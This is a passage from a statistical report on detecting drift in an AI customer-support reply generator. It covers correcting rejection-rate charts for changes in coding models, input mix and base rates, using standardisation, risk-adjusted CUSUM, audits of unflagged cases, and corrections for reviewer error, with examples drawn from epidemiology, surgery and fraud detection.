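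Public health statisticians have long dealt with this problem. In 1999, the United States began coding deaths under a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases. One revised rule made coders more likely to attribute a death from pneumonia to the illness that had led to it, so pneumonia deaths would have seemed to fall. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured such effects by coding a large sample of 1996 death certificates under both editions. For each cause they calculated a *comparability ratio*, the number of deaths under the new edition divided by the number under the old one.

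The comparability ratio for septicaemia was 1.19. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* uses it to adjust the 1998 count to 379 deaths, compared with 376 in 1999. Without the adjustment, septicaemia deaths would have appeared to rise by almost a fifth. The department's *Caution on Assessing Trends in Causes of Death* adds that a coding change can also hide a real change.

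The support team can do the same by having the old and new coding models both label one set of past rejections. In the example, the ratios would be 1.5 for factual errors, 0.5 for tone, 0.75 for policy and 1 for incomplete answers. Multiplying the baseline counts by these ratios gives 84, 21, 21 and 14, which removes the false signal. With only 140 rejections, the factual ratio would have a standard error of about 0.1, so recoding several weeks' worth would be better.

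The ratios apply only while the rejections resemble those in the recoded sample. If the generator makes new kinds of mistakes, the two coding models may disagree about them in new ways, so the team should avoid changing the coding model and the generator in the same week. It can also keep an anchor set of rejections with trusted reasons to detect unannounced vendor changes to the coding model.

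## Correcting for a changed input mix

A rejection chart can give a false alarm when customers start asking harder questions, even if the records are perfectly consistent. The *input mix* is the proportions of each kind of request that reaches the generator. An *input-mix shift*, which machine-learning researchers usually call covariate shift, is a change in those proportions.

Suppose every request to the support team is about billing or a technical problem. In the baseline period, reviewers reject 2% of billing drafts and 10% of technical ones. Technical requests make up 37.5% of the total, so the overall rejection rate is 0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 10% = 5%. The table shows two ways the record could later change.

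| | Baseline | Case 1: buggy app release | Case 2: price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing share of requests | 62.5% | 37.5% | 85% |
| Technical share of requests | 37.5% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Billing rejection rate | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Technical rejection rate | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Total rejection rate | 5% | 7% | 4.35% |

In case 1 the generator handles both kinds of request as well as before, but the total rejection rate rises to 7%. The p-chart would signal after about seven days on average, and the CUSUM after about four. In case 2 the generator gets worse at both kinds of request, but the total rejection rate falls because most requests are now easy. The p-chart would signal about once in 660 days, usually because the rate had crossed its lower limit, so the team might conclude that the generator had improved.

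Case 2 is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a total moves one way while all its parts move the other. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, but Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the warning about mixing distinct records to Udny Yule in 1903. The Dutch death rate shows the same effect. It rose from 8.63 to 8.70 per thousand between 1991 and 1997. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, calculate that falling death rates at given ages lowered it by 0.075 a year, while the ageing of the population raised it by 0.087.

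### A chart for each type of request

The simplest remedy is to chart billing and technical drafts separately. In case 1 both rates stay at their baseline values, so neither chart should signal more often than before.

In case 2, 400 reviews a day cover 2,380 billing drafts and 420 technical drafts a week. Reviewers would reject about 48 of the billing drafts at the baseline rate, but they now reject about 71. With limits at three standard deviations, the billing chart has about a 63% chance of signalling each week. The technical chart has only about a 7% chance, because 420 drafts are too few to reveal a rise from 10% to 12%. The team can partly fix this by reviewing a larger share of the technical drafts, provided it records each draft's chance of selection.

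As with separate charts for reasons, the limits need a correction for the number of charts.

### Standardising to the baseline mix

A team that wants a single number can calculate what the total would have been with the baseline mix. This is *direct standardisation*:

**standardised rate = Σ (baseline share × current rejection rate)**

In case 1 the result is 0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 10% = 5%, so the apparent rise disappears. In case 2 it is 0.625 × 3% + 0.375 × 12% = 6.4%, which shows a deterioration that was not visible in the total.

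The method is much older than control charts. In December 1843 Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing the health of English districts by the average age at death. The actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that districts with different age structures can't be compared that way. According to Keiding and Clayton, Neison apparently worked out the method over Christmas and presented it in January.

Standardised rates become noisy when one type of request grows rare. In case 2, technical drafts are 15% of the sample but still have 37.5% of the weight, so a few chance rejections of technical drafts move the result a lot. A weekly chart of the standardised rate would have only about a 28% chance of signalling each week.

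*Indirect standardisation* avoids most of this noise. The team applies the baseline rejection rates to the current requests to calculate the expected number of rejections, then compares it with the actual number. In case 2, the team expects about 90 rejections a week and gets about 122, a ratio of 1.36. A chart of the excess has about a 65% chance of signalling each week. In case 1, the expected and actual numbers are both 196.

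The disadvantage is that ratios from weeks with different mixes aren't comparable. If the generator had deteriorated by the same amount with the baseline mix, the ratio would have been 1.28 instead of 1.36. For this reason, Yule called the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all". The problem matters less for an alarm, which only has to establish that the ratio is above one, than for a report that compares months.

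Both methods can also hide changes that cancel out. If the billing rate fell to 0.8% and the technical rate rose to 12%, the directly standardised rate would still be 5%. The team should therefore keep the rates for each type next to any summary rate.

### Splitting a change into two parts

After an alarm, the team will want to know how much of the change came from the mix. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula for this in 1955:

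**change in total = Σ (change in share × average rate) + Σ (change in rate × average share)**

The first sum is the mix part and the second is the within-type part. Each average is halfway between the old and new values. In case 1 the total rose by two percentage points, and the formula divides the rise as follows.

| Request type | Change in share | Average rate | Mix part | Change in rate | Average share | Within-type part |
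|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | −25 points | 2% | −0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Technical | +25 points | 10% | +2.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Total | | | +2.0 | | | 0 |

In case 1, the change in mix accounts for the whole rise. In case 2, the mix part is −1.91 points and the within-type part is +1.26 points, which add up to the observed fall of 0.65 points. With real data, neither part would be exactly zero. With one week of reviews, the within-type part in case 1 would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, even if the baseline were known exactly.

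The split depends partly on a convention. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) also describes Kitagawa's three-part version, which separates the interaction between the two changes. Applied to case 2 with the baseline as the reference, it gives −1.80 for the mix, +1.38 for the rates and −0.23 for the interaction. The team can use either version but shouldn't switch between them. Both need only the shares and rejection rates, so an analyst can do the calculation without access to customers' messages.

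More complicated versions replace the table of request types with a statistical model of many features. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) warn that such methods can attribute a difference to the wrong source. The table is easier to check when there are only a handful of request types.

A within-type change may have a cause other than drift. The reviewers may have become stricter, or technical questions may have become harder in a way the two types don't capture.

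### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

The same problem arises when hospitals monitor surgeons' death rates, because some surgeons operate on much sicker patients than others. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) estimate each patient's risk of death and adjust the CUSUM score accordingly.

One study used records of 6,994 heart operations at a British centre. It fitted a model to the first two years of data, which covered 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, to predict the risk of death from a standard score of the patient's condition before surgery. The predicted risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%. An ordinary CUSUM for the trainee surgeons signalled in March 1995 that they were doing better than their peers. Another signalled in late 1994 that an experienced surgeon was doing worse. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment,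 because the trainees had easy cases and the experienced surgeon had hard ones.

For the support team, the model would estimate the chance of rejection from features of the request, such as its type, language and product. Call this chance p. The chart tests whether the *odds* of rejection, p/(1 − p), have risen by some factor Q for every request. With Q = 1.5, a 2% chance becomes about 3% and a 10% chance becomes about 14%. The score for each draft is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

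**rejected: ln Q − ln(1 − p + Qp)**

**accepted: −ln(1 − p + Qp)**

Here are three drafts in a row, with the total starting at zero.

| Draft | Expected chance of rejection | Decision | Score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine billing question | 2% | Rejected | 0.405 − 0.010 = +0.396 | 0.396 |
| Ordinary technical question | 10% | Accepted | −0.049 | 0.347 |
| Complicated technical fault | 30% | Rejected | 0.405 − 0.140 = +0.266 | 0.612 |

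The rejected billing draft raises the total more than the rejected draft about the complicated fault, because its rejection was less expected. Accepting a hard draft lowers the total more than accepting an easy one. As in the ordinary CUSUM, the total never falls below zero, and the team chooses the signal threshold by simulation.

Without that floor, the score would fall by an average of 1.7 a day in the baseline period and 2.3 a day in case 1, so the extra technical questions don't push it towards an alarm. In case 2 it rises by about 0.7 a day, and the chart eventually signals even though the total rejection rate is below normal.

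A simpler chart adds up actual minus expected rejections, so a rejection scores 1 − p and an acceptance scores −p. It is easier to explain but slower to detect a change. Steiner and colleagues calculated that if the odds of death doubled, this chart would take 485 patients on average to signal, compared with 215 for the likelihood version with the same false-alarm rate.

Even with risk adjustment, the false-alarm rate still depends on the input mix. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a change in the patient mix could almost double the expected number of false alarms. The team should therefore repeat the simulation that set its threshold after any lasting change in the kinds of requests.

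The chart also depends on the quality of the baseline model. *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM* suggests that a hospital with little baseline data may benefit from updating the model after monitoring starts. But if the team keeps refitting the model on new reviews, its predictions will gradually adjust to the generator's mistakes, as a moving baseline does. It seems safer to collect more baseline data before monitoring starts, then keep the model unchanged and refit it only when the team would also reset the chart's limits.

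### Choosing the types

With too few types, a local failure can go unnoticed. Suppose refund questions are 20 of the 250 billing drafts the team reviews each day, and their rejection rate jumps from 2% to 12%. The overall billing rate rises only from 2% to 2.8%, so a daily billing chart would take about 20 days on average to signal. A weekly chart of refund questions alone would almost certainly signal in the first week. In Li's tests with a localised decline, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, but one that tracked each topic did.

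Coarse types can even reverse a conclusion. Keiding and Clayton recount a calculation that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard published in 1882. Of the Danish doctors in the records, 341 died between 1815 and 1870. National death rates by age predicted 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where people died younger. Westergaard expected 392 deaths when he used separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside, so the doctors were healthier than their neighbours.

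Westergaard advised subdividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. This is a good test with enough data, but a support team would soon have too few drafts in each group. If it divided its 400 reviews a day evenly among 40 types, each with a 5% rejection rate, it would expect 3.5 rejections per type each week. With the usual three-standard-deviation limits, a weekly chart for one type would miss a doubling of its rejection rate about three weeks in four, and at least one of the 40 charts would give a false alarm in about a quarter of stable weeks.

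I would start with three to six request types with clearly different baseline rejection rates, and add a smaller type if its failures would be especially serious. The risk-adjusted CUSUM can account for finer differences without a chart for each, but it combines all requests into one score, so an important small type still needs its own chart.

Software can also search for types that people didn't think of. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first separates the effect of changed inputs from that of changed outcomes for the same inputs, then checks whether either has caused a large decline in some subgroup. A search like this will sometimes pick out a subgroup whose decline is due to chance, so the team should confirm the result on new reviews before adding a chart.

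The team can also group requests by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Clusters of similar requests can then serve as types. But if the team recalculates the clusters every month, "cluster 7" may contain refund questions in May and delivery questions in June. A new version of the embedding model can have the same effect. The team should therefore fix the embedding model and the cluster centres during the baseline period and store their version with each record. Even then, the software will assign a new kind of question to the nearest old cluster, however poorly it fits.

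### Requests unlike any in the baseline

Suppose the company launches a home alarm system, and questions about it become a tenth of the traffic. Reviewers reject 15% of the drafts answering these questions and 5% of the others, so the overall rejection rate rises to 6%. The team can't tell whether the generator has got worse at answering the new questions, because nobody asked any during the baseline period. Standardisation can't be applied to them either, because they have no baseline share or rejection rate. A risk model would still produce an expected rejection rate, but only by assuming that the new questions resemble old ones.

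Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by limiting the comparison to inputs that are common in both periods. They train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, and give the most weight to inputs that it can't confidently assign to either period. Their method then splits a drop in performance into three parts:

- Hard but familiar inputs have become more common.
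- The model does worse on inputs of the kind seen in both periods.
- The model does badly on inputs that used to be rare or absent.

For the support team, the second part is the best evidence of drift. The third shows that the generator has a problem, but not that it has deteriorated. Drafts about the alarm system account for the whole one-point rise. The team should report the rejection rate for these drafts separately and decide whether 15% is acceptable in itself. After about a month, the team will have enough data to set a separate baseline for them.

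To correct for a changed input mix, the team first has to notice that new kinds of request are arriving. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, applied control charts to the inputs of medical imaging software. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, their method detected a rise in unsuitable images from 0–1% to 3–5% within two days. The result depended heavily on which image features they used. Features learned by a neural network could separate chest X-rays from other scans, but simple statistics such as average brightness couldn't. A support team could chart the distance from each request to its nearest cluster centre, but it should first test whether that distance distinguishes unfamiliar requests from familiar ones.

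### What not to adjust for

Adjustment should use only features that the generator can't influence. Suppose reviewers reject 4% of short drafts and 12% of long ones, and one draft in eight is long, so the overall rejection rate is 5%. An update makes the generator wordier, so half the drafts are now long and the rejection rate rises to 8%. If the team standardises by length, the adjusted rate is still 5%, and the adjustment hides the fault that the chart was meant to detect.

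Simpson's paper addressed this distinction between causes and effects. Keiding and Clayton retell its example, in which a baby handles a pack of playing cards and dirties mostly the red cards and the court cards. In the full pack, colour is unrelated to whether a card is a court card. Sorting the cards into clean and dirty creates a relationship between them within each group, because dirt is an effect of both. The same figures could describe a medical treatment, with the patients' sex in place of dirt, and then separating the patients by sex would give the right answer. The team therefore can't decide what to adjust for from the numbers alone.

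The number of tool calls, the generator's confidence score and a topic label assigned from the draft are all unsafe for the same reason as length. Human judgements can be unsafe too. Steiner and colleagues note that the standard surgical score left out some real risk factors because surgeons assess these themselves and could exaggerate them enough that their results always looked better than predicted. For the same reason, the people responsible for the generator should not rate how difficult each request was.

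Even a feature of the customer's message can depend on the generator. If bad replies make customers write back angrily, adjusting for angry messages would hide part of the damage. The generator can also change the mix by passing difficult requests to human staff. In the surgical data, a senior surgeon took over when a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, and the case then counted as the senior surgeon's. Steiner and colleagues point out that such transfers could leave trainees with fewer deaths than the risk model predicts, although trainees did no better than expected on the adjusted chart. The support team can avoid both problems by classifying each conversation from the customer's first message and keeping handed-over requests in the log.

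## Correcting for a changed base rate

Standardising to a baseline mix works when the team can tell the type of each request as it arrives. It doesn't work when the change is in the *base rate*, which is how often the thing the model is meant to detect, such as fraud, really occurs among the cases. This change is a *base-rate shift*, which machine-learning researchers usually call label shift or prior shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example.

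### More rejections from an unchanged model

Suppose a bank's model checks 100,000 transactions a week, of which 2% are fraudulent. The model flags 90% of the frauds and 3% of the honest transactions. Analysts review every flag and reject the false ones. Assume they are always right, although in practice people can become less attentive when fraud is rare. Each week, the model then raises 1,800 correct flags and 2,940 false ones, so the analysts reject 62% of the flags.

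If fraud halves to 1%, the model produces 900 correct flags and 2,970 false ones, and the analysts reject 77% of all flags. The rejection rate rises because there is less fraud to find. The model is as good as before, and the number of false flags hardly changes.

Let B be the base rate, d the share of frauds that the model flags, and w the share of honest transactions that it wrongly flags. Then

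**rejected share of flags = (1 − B)w / (Bd + (1 − B)w)**

With almost 5,000 flags a week, the standard deviation of the rejection rate is only about 0.7 percentage points. A fall in fraud from 2% to 1.8% is enough to push the rejection rate above the upper limit of a p-chart.

Separate charts for different kinds of transaction wouldn't fix this. Lipton, Wang and Smola explain why with a medical example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). A patient with a cough is much more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than at other times. Similarly, when fraud halves, a large overnight payment is less likely to be fraudulent than an identical payment was before, so the baseline rejection rate for such payments no longer applies.

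The rates d and w don't have this problem, because each is calculated from only frauds or only honest transactions. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated a classifier with fixed error rates while the base rate fell from 50% to 5%. Its F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.36, but its measured error rates hardly moved. They also tested a fixed model on real electricity-market records. Its F1 score had a correlation of 0.55 with the base rate, while its two error rates had correlations between 0.11 and 0.14. Unrelated series often have correlations at least that large.

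### Two explanations for the same record

A rejection rate of 77% could also mean that the model has got worse. The table compares three possible causes.

| | Flags | Correct flags | False flags | Rejected | Missed frauds | Missed frauds as share of unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4,740 | 1,800 | 2,940 | 62% | 200 | 0.2% |
| Fraud halves to 1% | 3,870 | 900 | 2,970 | 77% | 100 | 0.1% |
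| Model finds only 45% of frauds | 3,840 | 900 | 2,940 | 77% | 1,100 | 1.1% |
| Model flags 6% of honest transactions | 7,680 | 1,800 | 5,880 | 77% | 200 | 0.2% |

The number of flags rules out the last cause, which would have led the model to produce twice as many. It can't distinguish between the other two, because their expected counts differ by 30 and chance alone moves the weekly count by about 60.

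More weeks of flags and rejections would hardly help distinguish a change in the base rate from a change in the detection rate. The number of correct flags is 100,000 × B × d, so halving either rate has the same effect, and the analysts' record gives only the product of the two. The base rate otherwise affects only the number of honest transactions, which rises from 98,000 to 99,000 when the base rate halves, and a tiny change in w would hide that.

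Monitoring the transactions themselves may not help either. Suppose half of the fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary purchases perfectly. The transactions that reach the model then look exactly as they would if fraud had halved, and the model flags as many as it would in that case. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the link between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs look the same, no calculation on the inputs alone can detect it. In the paper's tests, such changes had no effect on any of the label-free measures.

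A falling rejection rate can be just as misleading. If the bank makes its model more cautious about flagging transactions, so that it flags 70% of frauds and 1% of honest transactions, the analysts reject only 41% of flags, but missed frauds rise from 200 to 600. Something similar may have happened at Meta in early 2025, after the company relaxed its content rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that moderation mistakes fell by half and Facebook removed less content, while violent content and harassment became more common.

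### Auditing the unflagged cases

The two explanations predict very different numbers of missed frauds, so the bank should check a random sample of the transactions that the model didn't flag. In a sample of 1,000, it would expect to find about one fraud if the base rate had halved and about 11 if the model was finding only 45% of frauds. Suppose the bank concludes that the model has worsened if it finds five or more. It would wrongly conclude this about 0.4% of the time, and miss a real decline about 1.1% of the time.

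The audit can also be used to estimate the detection rate, d. If auditors find 11 frauds among 1,000 of the 96,160 unflagged transactions, the model missed about 1,060 in total. It correctly flagged 900, so d is about 900 ÷ 1,960 = 46%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 32% to 63%, but all of it is far below 90%.

Detecting a smaller decline requires a larger audit. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 80%, missed frauds would rise only from 0.21% to 0.42% of unflagged transactions. The bank would need to audit about 4,300 transactions for an even chance of exceeding a three-standard-deviation limit. Rarer fraud also requires a larger audit. Prati and de Faria use 284,807 real card transactions, of which only 0.173% are fraudulent. At that base rate, the bank would need to audit about 11,200 transactions to find 11 frauds after the detection rate halved.

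The bank can save effort by auditing more of the transactions that look risky, provided it weights the results by each transaction's chance of selection. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-assigned labels, recommends concentrating checks of unflagged cases where misses are likely. Suppose 80% of the 1,100 missed frauds are among the 5,000 unflagged transactions with the highest risk scores. Auditing 500 of these and 500 of the rest would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of missed frauds from about 320 to about 220. But the scores come from the model being checked. If it has missed a new kind of fraud that its scores don't reflect at all, the standard error rises to about 430, so I would use a purely random sample unless the scores come from another source.

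Many organisations never check low-scoring cases. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) notes that insurers can establish fraud only in the claims they investigate, and that they commonly investigate those with the highest predicted risk and never those with the lowest. A model trained on the results can become worse at finding fraud. Earlier researchers corrected for this using claims that an insurer had chosen at random to investigate.

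The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a random comparison group to assess its model, which flags risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control sample. A ratio like this can distinguish a fall in fraud from a decline in the model's ability to find it. At the bank, fraud's share of flagged transactions is normally 19 times its share of all transactions. The ratio rises to 23 if fraud halves and falls to 12 if the model finds only 45% of frauds.

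Outside estimates of the base rate are often too imprecise to replace the audit. In evidence to Parliament, DWP put advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021/22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024/25. Those ranges are compatible with a large fall, no change or a rise. Complaints are also an unreliable substitute. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the measured share of views going to rule-breaking content and confirmed user reports.

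### Errors and delays in the audit

When fraud is rare, even a few mistakes by the auditors can spoil the comparison. If they wrongly class 1% of honest transactions as fraud, they will report about 1.1% fraud among the unflagged transactions when the base rate has halved, which is the figure the bank would expect if the model had got worse. The bank should therefore have a second person check every suspected miss, which takes little work because there are only about a dozen. Dobi and colleagues take a similar precaution at Pinterest. When an alert fires, the language model labels the same sample again, and experts check the verdicts of rule-breaking that most influence the estimate before the team accepts that the change is real.

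Changes in how auditors work also matter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* shows that several kinds of harmful content became more prevalent, but attributes the increases largely to changes such as improved reviewer training.

Some frauds come to light only when a customer disputes the payment, which can take weeks. Prati and de Faria use the model's estimated probability of fraud until the true answer arrives. This can work for short delays if those probabilities are accurate. But if most answers arrive after the monitoring window has closed, the result consists mostly of the model's own estimates, which can't show that the model has become wrong. For a drift alarm, it is safer to wait and compare weeks whose results are equally complete.

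The bank should also chart the detection rate by number of frauds instead of by calendar time. Suppose the model catches 90% of 2,000 frauds one week and 45% of 1,000 the next. The pooled rate for the two weeks is 75%, because the good week had more frauds. An average over the latest 1,000 known frauds would fall to 45%. Prati and de Faria use a weighted version of this average, calculated separately for positive and negative cases. In tests on simulated and real data, changes in the base rate did not increase their method's false alarms.

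### Label-shift estimation

*Label-shift estimation* calculates the new base rate without new labels. Lipton and colleagues introduce it with the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. The model flags about 0.1% of patients in the autumn and 5% in January. The clinic wants to know how many patients really have pneumonia.

The method assumes that the disease has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. More precisely, the distribution of inputs within each class must stay the same. A fixed model then keeps its old error rates, because patients with pneumonia produce the same range of X-rays as before, and so do patients without it. The calculation has three steps:

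1. Measure d and w on old cases with known answers.
2. Measure q, the share of new cases that the model flags.
3. Find the base rate that would produce q with those error rates.

Since q = Bd + (1 − B)w, the two-class formula is

**B = (q − w) / (d − w)**

This correction has the same form as the formula for recovering a defect rate from a rejection rate. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) calls it Adjusted Count, and Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to epidemiologists in 1966. With more than two classes, there is one equation for each class the model can predict, and a computer solves them together. The method fails if the model can't tell the classes apart, since d − w is then zero.

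When fraud halves, the model flags 3.87% of transactions. The formula gives (3.87 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3) = 1.0%, which is correct. If the base rate instead stays at 2% but the model finds only 45% of frauds, it flags 3.84%, and the formula gives 0.97%. Anyone relying on the formula would mistake the whole loss of detection for a fall in fraud.

Label-shift estimation is unsuitable for deciding whether a model has drifted, because it assumes that the model's error rates haven't changed. If a bank used the formula to correct its rejection chart, it would mistake the effect of drift for a change in the base rate, and the alarm would not go off.

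González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, compared the adjusted count with a simple count of a classifier's positive results, using positive and negative reviews. When only the base rate changed, from 50% to 25%, the simple count had an average error of 7.7 percentage points and the adjusted count 1.8. They then kept the base rate at 50% but trained the classifier on one category of reviews and tested it on another. The simple count was off by 7 to 11 points, depending on which category was used for training, and the adjusted count by 9 to 15. They add that there is no general way to reliably identify which kind of change has happened.

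Lipton and colleagues suggest partly checking the assumption by reweighting the old labelled cases to match the estimated base rate and testing whether they resemble the new inputs. A mismatch is evidence against the assumption, but a match doesn't confirm it, because the check would miss fraudsters who imitate ordinary purchases.

Once an audit has confirmed the error rates, the bank can still use the formula to track the amount of fraud from week to week until the next audit, at no extra cost. The bank should keep w up to date, because small errors in w have a large effect on the estimate when fraud is rare. If w were really 3.5% and the bank still used 3%, the formula would estimate a base rate of 1% as 1.6%.

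### Base rates in generated text

A generator that refuses harmful requests works like the fraud model. If 2% of requests should be refused, and the generator refuses 90% of those and 3% of the others, reviewers who read only the refusals will reject 62% of them. If harmful requests fall to 1% and the generator's error rates stay the same, reviewers will reject 77%. Checking a random sample of the requests that the generator answered is the equivalent of auditing unflagged transactions. A new refusal policy can also change the base rate, even if users' requests stay the same.

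The support team reviews a random sample of all its drafts, but a base-rate shift can still affect its chart. Some customers ask questions that the company's documents don't answer, and the draft reply should state this instead of giving an invented answer. Suppose these are 5% of questions, and reviewers reject 24% of the drafts replying to them and 4% of all other drafts.

| | Questions with no answer in the documents | Rejected among these | Rejected among the rest | Total rejected |
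|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| New product has no help pages yet | 15% | 24% | 4% | 7% |
| Generator invents answers more often | 5% | 64% | 4% | 7% |

To distinguish the last two rows, someone has to record whether the documents contain an answer to each sampled question, preferably before seeing the draft. If the new product were the cause, about 420 questions in a week of 2,800 reviews would have no answer in the documents, compared with the usual 140. If the generator were inventing more answers, there would still be about 140 such questions, but reviewers would reject about 90 of the drafts answering them instead of 34.

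The person checking should search the full set of documents, not just the passages the generator retrieved. Otherwise a broken document search, which is a fault in the generator, would look like a rise in unanswerable questions.

A similar distinction applies when a language model reviews the drafts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction based on the judge's error rates can remain valid when the share of bad outputs changes, while the chance that a rejected output is bad generally changes with that share. The reviewer from the start of this report, for example, rejects 80% of bad drafts and 1.875% of good ones. When 4% of drafts are bad, 64% of rejected drafts and 0.8% of accepted ones are bad. If the share of bad drafts doubles to 8%, the rejection rate rises to 8.1%. Using the two error rates, the team would correctly estimate that 8% of drafts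 are bad. If it assumed that the 64% and 0.8% still held, it would estimate only 6%. The first estimate is correct only if the error rates haven't changed.

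## Checking whether the reviewer has changed

A falling catch rate can hide a rising defect rate. The table shows an average day with 400 reviews if the defect rate rises from 4% to 8% while reviewers come to trust the drafts and skim them, which lowers the catch rate from 80% to 40%. The false rejection rate stays at 1.875%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 16 | 32 |
| Bad drafts that reviewers reject | 12.8 | 12.8 |
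| Good drafts that reviewers reject | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Total rejections | 20 (5%) | 19.7 (4.9%) |
| Bad drafts that reviewers accept | 3.2 | 19.2 |

To notice this failure, the team has to measure the reviewers as well as the generator.

### Recovering the defect rate

With current values of s and f, the team can calculate the defect rate using the earlier formula, π = (r − f)/(s − f). *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave this correction for medical tests, where the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The formula gives (5 − 1.875) ÷ (80 − 1.875) = 4% before the change and (4.925 − 1.875) ÷ (40 − 1.875) = 8% afterwards.

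The second calculation works only because it uses the new catch rate. With the old rate, the formula gives 3.9%, and the team would conclude that the generator had improved slightly. This is a simple example of how corrected comparisons between models can have the wrong sign, a problem Fiedler (2026) studies in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

The correction divides by s − f, so any error in r has a larger effect on the corrected estimate as the catch rate s approaches the false rejection rate f. The table assumes that the true defect rate is 8%, that there are 2,800 reviews in one week, and that s and f are known exactly.

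| Catch rate | Rejection rate | Standard error of the estimated defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.1% | 0.7 points |
| 40% | 4.9% | 1.1 points |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.6 points |
| 5% | 2.1% | 8.7 points |

In practice the team has to estimate s and f too. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance for that case. If the team measures s on m bad drafts and f on k good ones, it is

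**[ r(1 − r)/n + π²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/k ] / (s − f)²**

Most drafts are good, so the last term has a much larger weight than the middle one. Suppose the team measures its reviewers on 50 bad drafts and 200 good ones in the baseline period. The estimated defect rate of 4% then has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about f. With 2,000 good drafts, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points.

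Edwards and colleagues use HIV tests to illustrate the problem. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, so the estimate hardly narrows down the true figure. The false-positive rate came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

The correction matters most when the raw rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of criticisms of scientific papers were similar. The model recognised 87.1% of similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3.2% of the other pairs as similar. With those error rates, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged but reduces a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%.

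The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the rejection rate fell to 1.5% and the team still used 1.875% for f, the estimated defect rate would be −0.5%. If such results persist for several weeks, the team's figures for the reviewers' error rates are out of date.

### How reviewers change

People who check a system that is usually right tend to stop checking properly. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, summarises research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found this complacency in both experts and novices. Training and instructions did little to prevent it, but vigilance recovered when the system's reliability varied. Reviewers are therefore likely to be less careful with a generator that has worked well for months than with a new one.

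People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of visual search cases containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Airport screeners and radiologists show the same effect.

But people can also reject more when bad cases become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge 240 research proposals as if they were members of an ethics board. After 96 proposals, the researchers reduced the share of unethical ones for some participants. Those participants began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have approved earlier. In a simpler version, people called more purple dots blue once blue dots became rare, even when the researchers paid them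 to be consistent.

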